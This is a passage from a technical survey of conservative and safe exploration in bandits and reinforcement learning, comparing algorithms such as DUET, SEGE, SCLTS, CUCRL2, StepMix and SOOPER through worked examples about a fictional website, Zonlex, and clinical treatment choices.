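Work on the adversarial case in 2025 and 2026 instead used an additive constraint and a baseline that plays each action from time to time. Müller and colleagues kept the expected shortfall to at most 1 by mixing the baseline with a learner in phases.

In the first phase, the learner has so little influence that the mixture can lose at most 1 relative to the baseline. The algorithm doubles the learner's influence only once it estimates that the mixture has gained at least 1. In the second phase, the mixture can lose at most 2, and the phase ends only after an estimated gain of at least 2. If the mixture then loses the full 4 in the third phase, the net loss is at most 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. With any number of phases, earlier gains offset all but 1 of the current phase's possible loss.

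Müller and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of about √n/p and a lower bound of about √(n/p), where n is the number of rounds and p is the probability of the baseline's least likely action. Both bounds grow as p shrinks, so rare exploration can make learning very slow, though it protects the baseline just as well. Suppose Zonlex's default strategy shows each of the four alternative pages to 1% of visitors and the old page to the rest. For a million visitors, the upper bound is about 100,000 and the lower bound about 10,000. Showing only the old page would also give a regret of 100,000 if the pages kept their usual means.

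In March 2026, Hu and colleagues presented COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm for learners that see every result. It guarantees that the shortfall against the baseline grows slowly, and it also limits regret in two settings. Regret is close to √n against an adversary that reacts only moderately to the learner's past choices, and it grows only with a power of the logarithm of n when rewards are random with fixed means. The algorithm does not need to know which setting applies. Earlier methods achieved at most two of these three guarantees at once.

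Their October 2026 paper, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, extends this to learners that see only the results of their own choices. The algorithm, DUET, repeatedly compares both the learner and the baseline with the best fixed action so far. If the baseline has fallen far behind and the learner has not, DUET doubles the learner's influence. If the learner has fallen too far behind, DUET doubles the loss it allows and restarts cautiously. Unlike the algorithm of Müller and colleagues, it does not require the length of the run as an input.

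Hu and colleagues give an explicit limit on DUET's expected shortfall. For Zonlex's mixed default with p = 1%, the limit is 48 after 10,000 visitors and 62 after a million. A constraint that lets the learner lose 10% of what the default earns would permit losses of 500 and 50,000 if the default earns 0.5 per visitor. From about the 840th visitor on, a learner within DUET's limit would also meet the 10% constraint on average over many runs.

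The guarantee on learning is much weaker in practice. The bound on adversarial regret contains the cube of a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 visitors, that factor is 24 and its cube is almost 14,000. Even with the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound stays above the trivial limit of one unit of regret per round for more than six trillion rounds. DUET may learn far faster, but the theorem does not prove it.

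None of these results settles the question from 2016, which concerns a default that always plays the same arm and a constraint that holds in every round of every run. A company with a 10% allowance could make its fixed default explore by showing each of four other pages to 1% of visitors, which costs at most 4% of revenue even if those pages earn nothing. The rest of the allowance would cover DUET's shortfall on average after an initial period on the old page. But a small p would then increase the regret by a multiplicative factor, as α did in BudgetFirst, whereas the algorithm of Wu and colleagues only adds a fixed amount, apart from logarithms. Over a long enough run, the fixed amount adds less regret than the factor does, even with the square.

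## Can every single action be kept above the baseline?

When each round treats a different patient, as in a clinical trial, the main objection to the cumulative constraint is that it allows good results for some patients to offset harm to others.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) illustrates the problem with two treatments whose harm is measured separately from their benefit. One has an average benefit of 0.5 and never does harm, and the other has a benefit of 1 and always does harm. If the only rule is that at most 10% of all patients may be harmed, the best strategy gives the harmful treatment to 1,000 of 10,000 patients, even when the learner knows that it always does harm. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022), by the same researchers, explains that such a learner can violate the constraint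 in one round because it stayed within the limit in another. The paper accepts this when the constraint limits the use of resources, but not when safety is critical.

The objection is weaker for a conservative constraint on reward, because repeatedly choosing an option known to be poor would lower the learner's own reward, so the harm is mostly limited to exploration. But at α = 0.1, one early visitor in ten may still get a page that is worth nothing to them. The stage-wise constraint rules this out by setting a floor (0.45 in the Zonlex example) for the mean reward of every action.

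### Why waiting does not help

Under the stage-wise constraint, Zonlex may not try an unknown page even after a million visitors to the default page. The only guaranteed lower bound on the new page's mean is 0, and more data on the default page cannot raise it. The learner may try a new page only if existing information guarantees that its mean is at least 0.45.

*Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent generally cannot find the best action without ever taking a bad one, because some of the unknown actions may be bad. The paper identifies an exception for actions made of several parts, such as a list of recommended films. Its algorithm, I-UCB, shows every visitor a familiar list with one film replaced, whereas an A/B test would show a few visitors a completely new list, which might be terrible.

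Suppose the default list has ten films, each worth 0.5, for a total of 5. Replacing one with a worthless film leaves 4.5, exactly 90% of the default. Katariya and colleagues use a slightly different constraint, which counts films instead of adding up their value. It allows one film in the list to be worse than its counterpart in the default list. If the default consists of one hit worth 0.95 and nine films worth 0.45 each, replacing the hit with a worthless film satisfies their constraint but leaves only 81% of the value.

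Once I-UCB is confident that a new film is better than one on the default list, it puts the new film on the list. Without this step, nine of the ten films would never improve, and regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With it, regret grows only with the logarithm of that number, although regret is larger for longer lists.

### A small step away from the baseline

In a linear problem, the learner can take a small step from the baseline in a random direction. Suppose an action x is a list of doses of several drugs, with a mean reward of θ·x for unknown weights θ. The learner knows the baseline's doses x₀ and mean reward r, and it knows that the length of θ is at most S. It plays

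x = (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρζ,

where ζ is a random direction of length 1 and ρ is the size of the step. In the worst direction, ζ contributes −S to the reward, so the mean reward of the mixture is at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS. Setting this to at least (1 − α)r gives

ρ ≤ αr/(S + r).

With r = 0.5, α = 0.1 and S = 1, the largest safe step is 0.05/1.5 = 1/30, or about 3.3%. In the worst direction, the patient's mean reward is then (29/30) × 0.5 − 1/30 = 0.45, which is exactly the floor. The typical loss is smaller, about 0.017 per round, because the random directions cancel out on average.

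The step is safe from the first round, but it provides little information. It changes the reward a thirtieth as much as a full-sized step would, while the noise stays the same, so the learner needs about 30², or 900, times as many rounds to estimate a weight with the same precision. At α = 0.01, the largest step is 1/300, and the factor rises to 90,000.

These small steps also give the learner information about actions far from the baseline, because all actions share the same weights. The learner can treat an action as safe once the action's lower bound, taken from a confidence ellipsoid as in CLUCB, reaches the floor. More data shrink the ellipsoid, so the set of safe actions grows and can eventually include the best action. In a simulation by Khezeli and Bitar, the set was still growing after tens of thousands of rounds.

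### How long the learner must stay close

SEGE, Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, first finds the action with the highest estimated reward. It plays this action if the lower bound on its reward reaches the floor and the learner has enough data on every direction. Otherwise, it mixes a random action into a known safe action. The safe action is initially the baseline, but SEGE switches to a better one once it finds an action whose lower bound is at least the baseline's guaranteed reward.

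The amount of data SEGE requires in each direction grows with the square root of time. As a result, the expected number of exploration rounds over n rounds is on the order of √n, and the expected regret is at most on the order of √n log n. The proof assumes that the set of possible actions is an ellipsoid.

In 250 simulated runs, SEGE never fell below the floor. CLUCB, which is designed for the cumulative constraint, fell below it early on but had lower regret at first because it could explore more freely. The baseline in this simulation earned 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, which allowed SEGE to mix in up to 22.4% of a random action. A smaller permitted loss relative to the differences between actions would slow SEGE down much more.

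Moradipari and colleagues reduced the number of cautious rounds to the order of log n. Their argument starts from the best action, whose mean reward is above the floor by Δ0 + αr, the baseline gap plus the permitted loss. Once the learner's uncertainty about that action is smaller than this margin, the action must be in the set it knows to be safe. It is enough that the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much data the learner has on its least explored direction, reaches

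(2Lβ/(Δ0 + αr))²,

where L is the greatest length of an action and β is the radius of the ellipsoid. This threshold grows only logarithmically with time. If the learner does not know Δ0, it can use a lower limit on the gap, including zero.

Two algorithms use this condition. SCLUCB picks the safe action with the highest upper bound. SCLTS uses Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights at random from around the estimate and picks the safe action that would be best if those weights were true. SCLTS is easier to compute, but its regret bound is slightly worse, at √n (log n)^1.5 compared with √n log n. Both work with any closed, bounded and convex set of actions that contains the unit ball, so the set does not have to be an ellipsoid, as it does for SEGE. Another version sets the floor on a second measured quantity, such as a health score, instead of on the reward.

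The logarithmic bound on the number of cautious rounds depends strongly on the risk tolerance α. When the baseline is nearly optimal, the bound grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by 16. Under the cumulative constraint, halving α multiplies the number of baseline rounds in Yang and colleagues' calculation by at most four.

In one simulation, the baseline reward was 0.5 and α was 0.2, which put the floor at 0.4. SCLTS's reward started at about 0.475, rose as it learned and stayed above the floor for all 3,000 rounds shown. SCLTS relied less on the baseline than SEGE did, and its regret varied less from problem to problem.

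SCLTS was much faster in the simulation than the published condition suggests. With the stated settings, β is at least 1 and the best action beats the baseline by 0.14, so the threshold is at least 69. Each cautious round adds about 0.002 in the least explored direction. SCLTS should therefore have stayed close to the baseline for about 31,000 rounds, or about 200,000 at α = 0.1. The simulation apparently used a looser condition, so it is weak evidence of how long the version covered by the proof would take.

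### Several agents learning together

Sharing data could shorten this cautious phase. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, extend SCLUCB to a network of agents. In each episode, one randomly chosen agent selects an action, and all agents play it and observe their own rewards. They keep playing that action while they exchange results with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the average reward across the network. Communication therefore takes up rounds in which they try nothing new. With 100 agents, it takes nine rounds in the hundredth episode if the network is well connected (a second eigenvalue of 0.5) and 22 if it is poorly connected (0.9).

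Averaging over N agents reduces the noise by a factor of √N, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that regret falls by the same factor, apart from communication overhead. However, their confidence radius also contains terms that do not shrink as the network grows. In their experiments, these terms add up to about 3.5, while the noise term is below 0.1 even for a single agent. Adding agents therefore hardly improves the proven bound at these settings.

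The measured gains also levelled off. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten cut the estimation error by a factor of 3.1, close to the predicted 3.2, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 cut the error by only 7%.

The algorithm kept the average reward above the floor in every reported network, but the constraint does not protect each agent separately. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 for each of two agents, and a new action earns 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. The average is still 0.5, so the action is allowed. If the agents serve different hospitals, the original objection returns, because one hospital's gains offset another's losses in the same round.

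### Related tasks with a shared structure

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) gives each task its own action and its own floor, so one task's gains cannot offset another's losses. The tasks share information because their weights are combinations of a few common patterns. For 100 tasks with 100 weights each, separate learners would have to estimate 10,000 numbers. If two patterns are enough, the total falls to about 400, with 200 for the patterns and two for each task.

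For the first 100 rounds of a 10,000-round run, the Safe-AltGDmin algorithm mixes random steps into the baseline. It then alternates between estimating the patterns that tasks share and estimating how much of each pattern every task contains. After this phase, it plays the action that looks best for each task without first checking a lower bound, so safety depends on the estimates already being accurate enough.

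The stated regret over n rounds is on the order of √(rnT) for T tasks and r patterns, compared with dT√n when tasks with d weights each are learned separately. The first bound treats the overall size of the weights as a constant. But the paper also assumes that each task's weights have at least a certain size, so the overall size must grow with the number of tasks. The bound then becomes on the order of T√n, which is still better than separate learning by a factor of d, but regret per task no longer falls as tasks are added.

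The safety proof has a larger gap. It assumes actions are independent draws from a normal distribution, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase. An action chosen because it looks best under the current estimate depends on that estimate, so the proof does not cover how the algorithm chooses actions.

In experiments on synthetic data and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, Safe-AltGDmin never broke the constraint, while two methods without safety checks often did. These tests were easy because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 and, in the film experiment, all tasks had identical weights, which is the best possible case for sharing information between tasks.

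### When actions cannot be blended

All these linear methods need actions that can be mixed and a reward that changes gradually between them. Zonlex cannot show a visitor 3% of a new page, and it cannot use the default page's performance to put a lower limit on the reward of an unrelated page. Even when mixing is possible, a small step is safe only if it cannot cause a sudden loss. A drug that reacts badly with the standard treatment at any dose would violate this condition. A known limit on how fast the reward can change is enough for a safe first step, even if the reward is not linear. But without a model that connects distant actions, the learner has to expand gradually from the actions it knows.

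A learner with separate options can choose between them at random. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, do this with a limit on expected cost, such as the risk of a side effect. Their algorithm sets the probabilities so that the limit holds under every cost function consistent with the data. If the limit is 10% and a known treatment has no risk, the first patient can receive an untested treatment with a probability of 10%, since its risk cannot exceed 100%.

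Each patient's lottery must meet the limit separately, so a low risk for one patient cannot offset a high risk for another. But as the paper states, the guarantee covers the lottery, not the treatment the patient draws. In the example with two treatments, the best lottery gives every patient a 10% chance of the harmful one, so about 1,000 of 10,000 patients would still receive it. For Zonlex, the same method would amount to an A/B test with 10% of the traffic.

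Chen and colleagues therefore accept a small number of violations. Their learner may try any option until the data show that it is unsafe. The expected number of unsafe trials grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For the treatment that always does harm, the main term of their bound is about four patients out of 10,000. It rises to about 207 for a treatment that harms 20% of patients when the limit is 10%, because that harm is harder to detect.

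For linear problems, Chen and colleagues argue that small violations are often tolerable in practice. A dose slightly above the limit has almost the same effect as one just below it, and because the limit applies to an average, some patients will have side effects even at a permitted dose. Allowing small violations means the learner does not need to know a safe region in advance, and it reduces regret from order √n to order (log n)². This argument suits gradual dose changes better than unrelated treatments, where the first trial of an unknown option may far exceed the limit.

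## What changes when actions affect later situations?

A bandit learner can always rebuild its budget by returning to the baseline, because its earlier choices don't affect what the baseline earns. This is no longer true when actions change later situations. A pushy sales page may earn well today but put off a regular customer, who then buys less from the baseline page too.

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the average reward of each action and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy's value function gives the average total reward the policy earns from each starting state. In some problems this total covers an episode, a fixed number of steps after which the process restarts, while other problems continue without a reset.

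### An action that looks safe

Suppose a regular customer of Zonlex is satisfied, keen or annoyed, and each visit is one step.

| Customer | Page shown | Average reward | Customer at the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Default | 0.5 | Satisfied |
| Satisfied | Sales page | 0.9 | Annoyed |
| Satisfied | Guide | 0.4 | Keen |
| Keen | Default | 0.8 | Satisfied |
| Annoyed | Default | 0.2 | Satisfied with probability 10%, otherwise still annoyed |

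The baseline policy always shows the default page, so a satisfied customer stays satisfied and Zonlex earns 0.5 per visit. The best long-run policy alternates between the guide and the default page and averages 0.6.

At α = 0.1, the required total rises by 0.45 per visit. With an empty budget, a test based only on the next reward would accept the sales page and reject the guide, and both decisions would be wrong. An annoyed customer stays annoyed for ten visits on average. During those visits the default page earns only 0.2 per visit, so showing it lowers the budget by 0.25 each time. The next table gives the average budget if Zonlex shows the sales page once and the default page afterwards.

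| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget after the visit | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.21 | −1.20 | 0.01 |

The learner breaks the constraint on the third visit and does not meet it again until the 52nd. To try the sales page safely, it would first have needed to save a budget of 1.2, which takes 24 visits to the default page. If annoyed customers never forgave, the budget would keep falling, and any amount saved beforehand would eventually run out.

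This calculation compares the learner with a baseline that ran from the first visit and never annoyed the customer. Comparing the learner instead with what the baseline would earn from the learner's present state would hide the damage. The default page earns only 0.2 from an annoyed customer, so the required total would rise by just 0.18 per visit.

### Four candidate constraints

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the first analysis of conservative exploration in Markov decision processes. The paper considers four ways to write the constraint and rejects three.

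The simplest approach is to replace each arm's mean with the long-run average reward of the policy in use. But a policy's long-run average can be far from what it earns in the learner's current state. For example, a policy that shows every satisfied customer the sales page averages about 0.26 per visit in the long run. If the learner runs it for one visit and then returns to the baseline, the budget under this constraint falls by 0.19 for that visit and rises by 0.05 for each later one. It appears to recover after four default visits, when the customer is probably still annoyed.

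A constraint on received rewards avoids this problem, but no algorithm can guarantee it, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. Allowing for luck would require extra slack that grows with the square root of time. Garcelon and colleagues object that this makes the constraint looser over time, although the slack shrinks as a share of the total reward.

A constraint on the average over many runs fully accounts for how actions change later states, but a learner sees only one run and cannot measure that average. To check the constraint, it would have to simulate its own behavior in an estimated model of the environment. This would take an enormous amount of computation, and the error in the simulated total would grow with time because the model improves too slowly to offset the increasing length of the run.

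Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of policies that the learner actually ran as fixed. They require its expected total reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's expected total from the same starting state, at every step and with high probability. This version of the constraint still includes each policy's effect on later states, and a learner can check it with a model estimated from its data.

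The constraint does not account for good or bad luck. In the example, it counts the loss from an average period of annoyance against the learner, no matter how quickly this customer forgives. About 1.5% of customers would still be annoyed after 40 default visits, and the constraint would count most of the revenue lost from them as if Zonlex had earned it.

### How CUCRL2 tests a policy

Garcelon and colleagues built their algorithm, CUCRL2, on UCRL2, an optimistic learner for problems without resets. It works in phases, each with a single policy:

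1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its data and puts a confidence range around each. Every model within these ranges is plausible.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average that any plausible model allows.
3. It evaluates this policy again in the plausible model that is worst for it.
4. It tests whether the expected total of all policies so far, including the new one, would meet the constraint even under the pessimistic estimates.
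5. If so, it runs the new policy for one phase. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

The test has to cover the whole phase, so the algorithm needs a limit on the phase's length. Each phase may be at most one step longer than the one before. A phase ends sooner if the learner has tried some action in some state more often during that phase than in all earlier phases combined.

The test also has to account for the state in which each policy starts. The span of a policy is the largest difference that the starting state can make to its total reward in the long run. For the default page, starting with an annoyed customer instead of a satisfied one loses 3, and starting with a keen customer gains 0.3, so the span is 3.3. Over T steps, a policy with long-run average g and span s earns between Tg − s and Tg + s on average. Apart from a small numerical tolerance, the test is therefore

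sum over all phases j of [Tⱼ(gⱼ − (1 − α)g₀) − sⱼ] − (1 − α)s₀ ≥ 0,

where Tⱼ is the length of phase j, gⱼ and sⱼ are the pessimistic average and the span of its policy, and g₀ and s₀ belong to the baseline. The published test omits the factor 1 − α for past phases, and without it baseline phases could never build up a budget. The proof includes it.

Subtracting a span for every phase makes the test very cautious. A baseline phase adds 0.05 to the budget per step, but 3.3 is subtracted once per phase, so the budget grows only if the phase lasts more than 66 steps. Phases lengthen by at most one step at a time, so CUCRL2 would first try a completely unknown policy after about 150 phases, or 11,300 steps. Most of this wait is unnecessary, because the state cannot jump between consecutive baseline phases. Treating them as a single phase would shorten the wait to about 380 steps.

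Baseline phases are more useful here than in a bandit problem because they let the learner observe how one state leads to another. CUCRL2 uses these observations to evaluate other policies.

### What the guarantee assumes

Garcelon and colleagues proved that CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step with high probability and that its regret grows with the square root of time, as it does for UCRL2. But the number of baseline steps can also grow with the square root of time, whereas for a conservative bandit learner it stays nearly constant.

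The proof requires that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other. It therefore doesn't cover problems where harm is irreversible, or the example above, where the default page never annoys a satisfied customer. If the default page annoyed satisfied customers on 1% of visits, a satisfied customer would take about 100 visits to become annoyed under the baseline. The bound on baseline steps includes the square of the longest travel time between two states under any policy. With three states, three actions and αg₀ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 12 billion steps. UCRL2's guarantee depends only on the travel time under the fastest policy, and Garcelon and colleagues left open whether a conservative learner can avoid the stronger requirement.

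In simulations, CUCRL2 explored much sooner than you would expect from these figures. One task was to manage a warehouse with room for six items, where the baseline earned an average reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 met the constraint in all 100 runs for every α tested, while UCRL2 often violated it early on. The other task was to maintain a machine with 121 states. At α = 0.001, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 violated it 53% of the time over the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns.

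In the warehouse simulations, the learner also re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data before each test. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the proof of the regret bound does not cover this step.

### Problems with episodes

The constraint is much simpler when learning is divided into episodes. Each episode starts afresh, so the learner can treat a whole policy like an arm and the policy's value over the episode like the arm's mean. Garcelon and colleagues' episodic algorithm, CUCB-VI, adds pessimistic estimates of the value of its exploratory episodes to the known values of its baseline episodes. It runs the new policy if the sum is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned.

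The number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically, and it depends on α and the baseline gap much as it does for bandits. The proof no longer requires every policy to reach every state. In a small grid world with α = 0.05, an optimistic learner without the test broke the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

These advantages depend on the reset being real. Suppose an episode is three visits by a satisfied customer. The default page earns 1.5, and the required value is 1.35. Showing the sales page on the first visit earns 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.23 = 1.33, which is slightly too little. Showing it on the last visit earns 1.9, because the episode ends before the customer's annoyance reduces any reward. If the same customer comes back for the next episode, the model has left out the reward lost on those later visits.

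### When every episode must meet the constraint

CUCB-VI can offset a bad episode with gains from earlier ones. If each episode is a different patient, this raises the same objection as the cumulative constraint does for bandits. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires that, with high probability, the policies in all episodes simultaneously have values of at least γ. The permitted loss per episode, κ, is the baseline's value minus γ. In the three-visit example with α = 0.1, γ is 1.35 and κ is 0.15.

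Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline with an optimistic policy inside each episode, because it cannot save up a budget across episodes. It constructs a series of candidate policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. It then uses its estimated model to calculate a lower bound on each candidate's value. Among the candidates whose lower bound reaches γ, it looks for the one with the fewest baseline steps.

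Suppose the lower bounds are as follows.

| Baseline visits before the switch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the value | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The candidate with two baseline visits is safe, and the one with a single baseline visit may not be. These two differ only in the second visit, so StepMix chooses at random there. It follows the optimistic policy with probability

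(1.40 − 1.35)/(1.40 − 1.20) = 25%

and the baseline otherwise. The mixture's lower bound is then exactly 1.35. If even the pure baseline's lower bound is below γ because the learner has too little data, StepMix runs the baseline until the estimate improves.

Exploration therefore begins at the end of the episode, where a mistake affects the fewest later steps. Once the baseline is known to earn 1.5, the learner can show an unknown page on the last visit with 30% probability. Even if that page earns nothing, the expected loss is only 0.15. As the estimates improve, the learner uses the optimistic policy for earlier and earlier steps, and eventually for the whole episode.

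Li and colleagues proved that StepMix satisfies the constraint and that its regret over K episodes is at most on the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ0(1/κ² + S/κ),

apart from logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The first term is the best possible even without a constraint, and the terms that depend on κ do not grow with the number of episodes.

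The StepMix paper describes its added regret as matching, up to a constant, the lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved for the cumulative constraint. However, that bound contains 1/(κ(κ + Δ0)), while StepMix's contains 1/κ². If the best policy beats the baseline by Δ0 = 0.6 per episode, StepMix's expression is five times the other at κ = 0.15 and 41 times at κ = 0.015. The two are close only when the permitted loss, κ, is not much smaller than the baseline gap, Δ0. Nobody has shown whether the stricter constraint makes the larger regret unavoidable.

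In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix reached the best policy without violating the constraint, while an unconstrained learner violated it in early episodes. Li and colleagues also compared StepMix with two methods designed for general loss limits. DOPE left the baseline sooner than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly chooses either the optimistic policy or the baseline at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Li and colleagues consider it less conservative because the chosen policy may fall below γ, even though the average over the random choice does not. StepMix has a milder form of this weakness, since its mixture can also draw a harmful action. Their example of a robot that suffers no damage while learning to walk is therefore overstated, because the constraint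 sets a minimum only for an episode's average reward and the robot could still fall.

### A budget inside each episode

*Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021), revised in 2023 as *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner fall behind a conservative policy by at most a fixed exploration budget in each episode. The learner keeps updating its estimate of this conservative policy from all the data so far, so the standard can rise over time. It follows an optimistic policy until the estimated shortfall is about to exceed the budget, then switches to the conservative policy.

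If the learner always explored from the first step, it would often use up the budget early and learn little about the later stages of an episode. In a medical treatment, it might try many first doses but few later changes. The algorithm therefore decides in each episode when to start exploring. It joins the exploratory parts of several episodes into a "meta-episode", which covers the same stages as one uninterrupted run of the optimistic policy.

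The takeover protects the patient only if the loss from a single exploratory step cannot exceed the whole budget. For example, the sales page gains 0.4 over the default page at once but loses 3 on average afterwards, so Zonlex ends up 2.6 behind even if it returns to the baseline right away. The learner can also continue exploring in a later episode only if the conservative policy leads it back to the stage where exploration stopped.

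The paper's regret proof covers problems with a finite number of states. For continuous states, such as blood values, only experiments support the method. In simulations of sepsis and HIV treatment, the algorithm learned while performing well relative to the baseline for every simulated patient. These tests are more realistic than a grid world, but the simulator determines how much harm an untested treatment can do.

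### Testing a policy without a model

All these algorithms except the last extension rely on a table of states and actions, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with recorded episodes. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, estimates a new policy's value by importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode according to how much more likely the new policy was to produce it than the policies the learner ran. The unknown transition probabilities cancel out in the ratio of these likelihoods, so the learner needs to know only how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions.

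Suppose the old policy showed the guide on 10% of visits and the new one shows it on 50%. An episode with three guide visits gets a weight of 5³ = 125. With ten, the weight is almost 10 million, and one episode could dominate the estimate. COPTIMIST therefore caps the weights, which makes the estimate slightly biased but much more stable. It then subtracts a confidence margin for every policy it has run and applies the cumulative test.

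The safety guarantee still holds when actions affect later situations, as long as the policies overlap enough that data from some is informative about the others. For example, a baseline that always shows the same page provides no information about a policy that always shows another. Under favorable conditions, the constraint adds regret on the order of Δ0/(αV(αV + Δ0)) over the whole run, ignoring logarithmic factors, where V is the baseline's value. The added regret has the same form for bandits.

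However, the proof's confidence margins are too wide for larger problems. In a simulation of a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, Daoudi and colleagues capped the margins at a value they chose, because the full margins made the learner too pessimistic. COPTIMIST still never broke the constraint and performed almost as well as the unconstrained learner. But the guarantee no longer holds with the narrower margins, and the test was lenient because α was 0.5, which allowed the learner to lose up to half of the baseline's reward.

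### Deep reinforcement learning

Daoudi and colleagues adapt the test to neural networks by keeping its structure and replacing its components. Any learning method can propose a policy. A second network predicts the policy's value from past data using fitted Q-evaluation. This method works backwards from the end of an episode, and at each step the network learns to predict the immediate reward plus the value already estimated for the next step.

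To measure uncertainty, they train this evaluator several times on different samples of the data. One version uses the spread of the results to build a confidence interval, which is reliable only with very large amounts of data. The other subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average prediction and has no theoretical guarantee.

In balancing a pole on a cart, the conservative learner stayed close to the baseline at first and then reached the maximum reward, while the unconstrained learner fell far below the baseline early on. The evidence is weaker for two simulated running robots, where the learner with α = 0.2 and five evaluators was safe most of the time but not always. The evaluators tended to overestimate new policies, so Daoudi and colleagues had to set a stricter α in the test than the one they wanted to guarantee. They also subtracted five standard deviations for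 one robot but only one for the other, because the second needed more exploration to learn. A company with a new problem would not know the right number in advance, and finding it by trial and error would cause the losses that the constraint is meant to prevent. Each experiment averaged only three runs.

### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a cautious existing policy, which may come from past data or a simulator, but it limits a separately measured cost instead of a loss of reward. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the sum reaches the limit, SOOPER takes the cautious policy's action instead.

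If the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6, and we ignore the discount on later costs, SOOPER accepts an action whose estimated further cost is 3 and rejects one whose estimate is 5. The test therefore accounts for how well the fallback would work in the state the action leads to. For the sales page, the corresponding estimate is how much the default page would earn from an annoyed customer.

SOOPER also trains the agent in a learned model of the environment, where it can try risky actions without harm. A training run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives, as its final reward, a low estimate of what that policy would still earn. This teaches the agent to find better ways to act that do not require the cautious policy to step in.

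Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, that the learned model's error ranges are correct and that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model. It also requires a large penalty for uncertainty. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the state has four dimensions, the noise is 0.1 and the confidence range is two standard deviations on each side. If the cost of a step is at most 1, a model uncertainty of only 0.001 adds almost 6 to its estimated cost. An agent with this penalty would hardly ever leave its cautious policy.

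Wendl and colleagues used neural networks as the model in their experiments. SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other recent methods on standard simulated tasks, and it worked on a real robot. This is strong evidence that a good fallback makes exploration practical on a larger scale, but the safety of the tested version depends on whether the networks estimate their own errors correctly.

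### Finding a safer baseline first

The quality of the baseline determines how much a learner can explore. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies problems with a finite number of states where the expected cost must stay within a limit in every episode, while an adversary may change the rewards. The learner starts with a baseline whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by a margin d. Like EpsMix, it chooses at random between the baseline and a new policy at the start of each episode.

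Suppose the limit is 2 and the baseline's cost is at most 1.9, so its margin d is 0.1. If a new policy's cost could be as high as 3, the learner can run it in only 9% of episodes. If the baseline's cost were 1, the learner could run the new policy in 50% of episodes. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore first uses its limited exploration to find a policy whose margin is at least half of ρ, the largest possible margin, and then uses that policy as its new baseline.

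Zuo and Stradi proved that MA-OPS satisfies the limit in every episode with high probability. Its regret after K episodes is on the order of √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √K/d if the learner keeps the original baseline. With 10,000 episodes, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, and ignoring all other factors, the bound is 110 instead of 1,000. They also proved that no safe algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on K, d and ρ, apart from logarithms.

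Even so, the cost limit multiplies the regret term that grows with the number of episodes, whereas StepMix's conservative constraint adds only a fixed amount. This is because the best policy under a cost limit may use the whole limit, which leaves no room for errors in the estimates, however long the learner runs. Under a conservative constraint on reward, the best policy earns more reward than required, so the learner can eventually follow it without a fallback.

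## Can a new policy be checked before it is run?

The algorithms so far learn by acting, so some visitors or patients receive untested options. A company with years of records could instead search those records for a better policy and keep its default until it finds one. Researchers call this task safe policy improvement. Given data recorded under the baseline π₀, an algorithm must return a policy π that satisfies

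V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's value and ζ (zeta) is the permitted loss. The failure probability δ covers misleading records.

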